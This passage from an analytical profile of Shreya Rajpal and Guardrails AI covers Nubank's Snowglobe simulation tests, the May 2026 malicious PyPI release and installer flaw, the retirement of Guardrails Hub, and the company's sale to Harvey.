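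A later experiment is better evidence of what Snowglobe is good for. Nubank tried 29 configurations of its card agent, using various openly available models, in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. Testing that many on customers would have been impractical. It picked a configuration built on Alibaba's Qwen3.5. In simulation, the model had failed to retrieve the right information in 35 percent of conversations, compared with 2.4 percent for the existing model, so the engineers revised its prompt before any customer used it. In the live test, self-service rose by 8.8 points with no significant change in satisfaction.

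All this worked even though the simulated customers were unrealistic. The median simulated customer wrote 111 words in a conversation, compared with 19 for the median real customer. Bank staff shown the text of 50 simulated conversations recognised 35 as simulated.

The more important test was whether Snowglobe could distinguish good versions of the delivery agent from bad ones. It ranked the best and worst of four versions correctly but swapped the middle two. A simpler simulator, made by just prompting a strong language model, ranked the best version last. The correlation between Snowglobe's scores and the real ones was 0.74, which Alcobaça and colleagues call high. But with only four versions, unrelated scores would correlate at least that strongly about a quarter of the time.

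Gupta also said in the talk that many of Nubank's agents now exceeded human quality. But in the paper by Gupta and colleagues, which has no authors from Guardrails AI, all five agents scored 1 to 24 points below the bank's human experts on satisfaction. He described the chart in the talk as out of date, so the agents may have improved since.

Rajpal told the audience that teams have to measure the gap between simulation and reality before they trust simulation results. Nubank's evidence suggests that simulation is useful for discarding weak candidates and finding faults early, but much less reliable for predicting how well an agent will do with real customers. The bank still used live tests for that.

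### How far driving shaped her views

In May 2023 Rajpal traced Guardrails to her own trouble with prompts, and mentioned self-driving cars only when a host asked about agents. In August 2025 she gave her self-driving work as the reason for another product, Snowglobe. She wrote on Product Hunt, a website for new products, that she had "spent years building self-driving cars at Apple". Her biographies are less explicit about that work.

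A month later the company gave another account of Snowglobe's origin. Guardrails AI's *Reliable AI Though Simulation Testing Webinar* (2025) says customers kept asking which guardrails they needed, how effective those were, and how to tell what was working, and it presents Snowglobe as the answer. The two accounts are compatible, since customers may have raised the problem and self-driving may have suggested the method. The self-driving account also makes better marketing, so it calls for some caution.

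She didn't invent the connection for the launch, however. Besides the 2023 interviews, she discussed parallels with self-driving on a podcast with Logan Kilpatrick and Nolan Fortman, probably in 2024, where she called the long tail "brutal". In January 2025, ODSC's *Mitigating AI Risk in Practice with Guardrails AI with Shreya Rajpal* (2025) covered her path from self-driving to start-ups. In it she argued that unreliability was holding back the use of AI, and one of her examples was Air Canada, whose chatbot had misinformed customers. Self-driving probably shaped how she thought about testing, but the case that it shaped Guardrails is weaker, because she had explained Guardrails well without referring to it.

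Her views on measurement fit that background. In an undated interview, Neural Compass' *How Do We Put Guardrails on AI?*, she argued that accuracy was no longer the right measure and that simulation might be the key to safety at scale. The agent that fails customers who have moved house shows one problem with accuracy. It is right 99.95 percent of the time, but that figure doesn't show that it fails the same kind of customer every time.

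By 2026 she was dividing evaluation into metrics and data. She thought engineers already had a workable method for metrics, tuning a judge model until its verdicts matched people's, but had not yet solved the problem of realistic test data. She may have been too optimistic about the judges. After tuning, the verdicts of one Nubank judge still differed from those of the bank's analysts on about a quarter of cases, and more simulated data would not correct that.

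When she discussed regulation with Kilpatrick and Fortman, she stressed the need for benchmarks and a better understanding of generative AI's risks. Benchmarks would let regulators set specific requirements, but the choice of test users would matter a great deal. If regulators relied on simulated customers like those Seshadri and colleagues tested, an agent could pass while failing many of the people whose English the simulation represents worst.

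## 2026: a security breach, the end of the Hub and the sale to Harvey

While Rajpal was promoting Snowglobe in 2026, developers were still downloading the older Guardrails package about 250,000 times a month, usually from PyPI, the public repository of Python software. In May, an attacker used PyPI to distribute malicious software disguised as a Guardrails update.

### The malicious release

At about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May, the attacker published version 0.10.1. It looked like a normal update to 0.10.0, but a few extra lines of code downloaded and ran another program when an application loaded the package. *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*, an analysis by the security company Gurucul, traces the breach to an employee's stolen access token for GitHub, where Guardrails AI kept its code. The attacker used the token to get the credentials for publishing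 on PyPI.

Guardrails was one of many targets. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), an entry in a public database of security problems in open-source software, attributes the release to a group called TeamPCP. The program was a worm that stole credentials from an infected computer and used them to infect any other packages it could reach. Hackread's *TeamPCP Used Mini Shai-Hulud Worm to Poison Over 400 npm and PyPI* reports more than 400 malicious versions of 172 packages within five hours.

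Security researchers found the malicious Guardrails release within about two hours, according to the maintainers' advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-XMPW-2VMM-P4P6* (2026). PyPI then quarantined the whole project. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) supports that timing, recording the quarantine in an update from about 8:05 that evening. During the quarantine, developers had to install the safe version from GitHub.

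The maintainers told anyone who had installed 0.10.1 to treat the computer as compromised and replace every key and password it could reach. They cancelled all access keys for Snowglobe and the Hub on the afternoon of 13 May, 44 hours after the release, and later published a clean version, 0.10.2. NVD's *CVE-2026-45758 Detail*, the official US record of the incident, lists 0.10.0 and 0.10.2 as safe.

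The maintainers found no evidence that user data had left through their systems or that the malicious version had contacted their servers. But the worm stole credentials wherever it ran and communicated with servers outside the company, so a theft from a developer's machine would probably not have appeared in Guardrails AI's logs.

The advisory gives no estimate of how many people installed the malicious version. At about 250,000 downloads a month, developers and automated systems would have fetched about 700 copies of Guardrails in an average two hours. Many of those would have been older versions, because careful developers specify the exact version they want. But even a few infections could do a lot of damage, since a single build server may hold credentials for a company's other systems.

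### The flaw in the Hub's installer

On 12 May, the day after the attack, a separate security flaw became public as CVE-2026-31233. When a developer installed a validator from Guardrails Hub, the installer ran a set-up script chosen by the validator's publisher without checking it properly. Anyone who managed to publish a malicious validator could have run code on the computers of developers who installed it.

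OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026) lists all versions up to 0.6.7 as affected and rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10. The score measures how easy an attack would be and how much harm it could do, not whether one has happened. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026) includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists no exploitation. The affected versions were also fairly old by then, since Cankurt's *Guardrails AI*, an independent review from April 2026, gives 0.9.2 as the latest release.

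### A safety tool from outside

Developers who stayed on version 0.6.7 would have avoided the malicious release but kept the installer flaw, while those whose systems installed every update immediately would have removed the flaw but might have picked up the worm on 11 May. A sensible compromise is to wait a few days before installing a new version, unless it fixes a known security problem. In May one day would have been enough, but only because other people were examining new releases as they came out.

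Guardrails' validators offered no protection against the attack because they check a language model's text, and the malicious code was in the package that runs them. A guard also operates inside the application, with access to users' requests and often to the keys for paid services. This gives attackers another way in, even though the guard makes bad answers less likely to reach users.

This is probably still a good tradeoff for an application that handles medical advice or bank accounts. It is less clearly good for a simple check, such as confirming that an interest rate is a number, which a developer can write in a few lines without the extra package.

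The breach isn't strong evidence that Guardrails AI was unusually careless, because attackers have since hit other packages for building AI applications. In October, hackers used compromised GitHub credentials to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, which connects applications to many models (Arghire, 2026, *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*). In November, attackers took about half an hour to release two malicious versions of Microsoft's own package for building agents (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*), although Microsoft has far more money for security than a start-up does.

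### The end of the Hub

In the summer, Guardrails AI retired the Hub's installer and the private registry that had supplied its validators. It also shut down the servers that had run some checks for users. In its guide to version 0.11.0, the company told developers to install each validator from PyPI as an ordinary public package. They no longer needed an access key. The guide gives no reason for the change, and neither it nor the maintainers' advisory connects the change with the breach.

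By late July, PyPI listed 76 projects from the company, 65 of them validators. One accepts an answer only if it is exactly two words long. Another rejects negative statements about a company called Sky Electric. The Sky Electric check supports Rajpal's argument that every application has its own rules, but also shows a limit to sharing validators, since hardly anyone else would need it.

Guardrails AI opened the Hub in 2024 with 50 validators and presented it as a community initiative that would grow as developers contributed. It gained only 15 overall in about two and a half years, though developers may have written many more for their own use.

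Simple rules work much as before, apart from a new installation command. Validators that rely on a trained model are harder to use, because users now have to run the model on their own computers or set up a server for it. Guardrails AI's *Remote Validation Inference* says that some of these models need tens of seconds on an ordinary processor but only milliseconds on a graphics processor (GPU). Few people will wait that long for a chatbot's reply, so a live application would need a GPU or a smaller model. The company had offered its hosted checks as a free preview, but users now have to pay for the hardware.

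Running a check locally does mean that private text can stay on the developer's machine. Guardrails AI's *Detect PII* describes a validator that uses downloaded models to look for names, email addresses and other personal data. Running it locally doesn't make it more accurate, though. It uses Microsoft's Presidio, which scored only 0.37 in Guardrails AI's own comparison.

The guide set a final cutoff of 6 August for the shutdown, but a profile in AI Engineer, checked against company sources on 28 August, gives 25 August. The company probably extended the deadline, since the later date is specific and comes from a check made after the first had passed. The company's documentation still gave 6 August in late October, but it also described the shutdown as upcoming, so nobody had been keeping that page up to date. Neither the guide nor the profile records the day the servers actually stopped.

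In late November, after the Hub's installer had been retired, Guardrails AI's *The Guardrails Hub* still listed 65 validators, and the page for the personal-data check gave the new installation command. Developers now get all the validators from the store where the attacker published version 0.10.1, so the precaution of waiting before updating applies to each validator as well as to the main package.

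### The sale to Harvey

Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, companies' legal departments and other professional firms, announced on 9 September 2026 that it had bought Guardrails AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* that Harvey had more than 3,000 customers, up from 1,300 in March, and annual recurring revenue above $400 million. Its new funding round valued it at $15.5 billion, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), which is Harvey's law firm and one of its customers.

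Rajpal, her co-founder Zayd Simjee and their team joined Harvey's product and engineering organisation and were to start immediately on its "Applied AI" work. The announcement, Harvey (2026), gives no new title for Rajpal. It also doesn't mention Diego Oppenheimer or Safeer Mohiuddin, whom AI Engineer names as the other two founders.

Neither Harvey nor Latham & Watkins, which advised Harvey on the purchase, disclosed the price, so the sale may have been a good return for the investors or a modest end for a company that had struggled to make money from a free package.

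Harvey's stated reason for the purchase was the reliability of its agents, which now work on legal tasks for hours or days. An error that is found only after delivery could already have reached a client. Harvey's chief executive, Winston Weinberg, said every law firm asks how Harvey knows what an agent will do before letting it near client work.

Long tasks are difficult even for an agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time, as in the earlier example. Over 100 steps, it would finish without a mistake only about 13 percent of the time. If checks caught and fixed nine mistakes in ten, the figure would rise to about 82 percent, but nearly one task in five would still contain errors for a lawyer to find.

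Harvey probably wanted the people more than the products. It promised that the team's "know-how" would underpin every agent it ships, and said their expertise would strengthen the checks and tests Harvey builds itself. Guardrails AI was Harvey's fourth purchase of the year. According to Legal IT Insider's *Harvey acquires data integration startup Lume* (2026), Harvey described the Lume purchase in March as its second of the year "focused on talent". It did not use that phrase for Guardrails AI, but it cited the package's 250,000 monthly downloads, which suggests that the team's reputation among developers also mattered.

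In her own statement, Rajpal said she started Guardrails because the hard part of releasing AI was "knowing how it behaves on the inputs nobody thought to test". That describes Snowglobe better than it describes Guardrails, whose first version came from the opposite situation, in which she already knew what a correct answer looked like. She did talk about rare cases in 2023, so the statement isn't wrong, but it simplifies the company's history.

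### Work for one company

Harvey has uses for both of her methods. Code can check whether a quotation matches its source, or whether a contract contains the clause an agent cites. Deciding whether a legal argument is sound requires judgment, and a validator that did this would face the same problems as other models that judge answers.

Simulation could help Harvey choose between models. Stanciuc reports that Harvey sends each task to the cheapest model that can handle it and has released its own legal model, built on the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3. Each change of model could introduce new mistakes, as Nubank found when a candidate for its card agent kept failing to retrieve information. Simulated clients would also let Harvey test agents without using confidential files. But confidentiality would make it harder to check whether the simulated clients resemble real ones, since engineers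 need real conversations to compare them with.

These are possible uses, and Harvey appears to have published no results from the team's work. There also seems to have been no public news since September about what Rajpal is working on.

Developers outside Harvey mainly need to know who will maintain the package, and the announcement doesn't mention any plans for it. Guardrails has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code, so Harvey can't take existing versions away from people who use them. But someone has to fix security flaws and keep the software working as model providers change their interfaces. Guardrails AI did this actively before the sale, going from version 0.9.2 in March to 0.11.0 by the summer. Harvey has some reason to continue, because a popular free package helps with hiring, but it earns nothing directly when a bank or a shop uses the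 package.

Snowglobe's users are in a weaker position because the simulations appear to run on the company's service, which developers connect to their agents with software the company published on PyPI. If Harvey closed the service, Nubank and other customers would have to build or buy a replacement. Harvey praised Snowglobe in its announcement but didn't mention whether businesses outside the legal industry will be able to keep using it. The same uncertainty affects Guardrails Pro, the paid service with hosted checks and technical support that Cankurt described in April. A business that depends on either should ask Harvey for a written commitment and keep its own copies of its test conversations.
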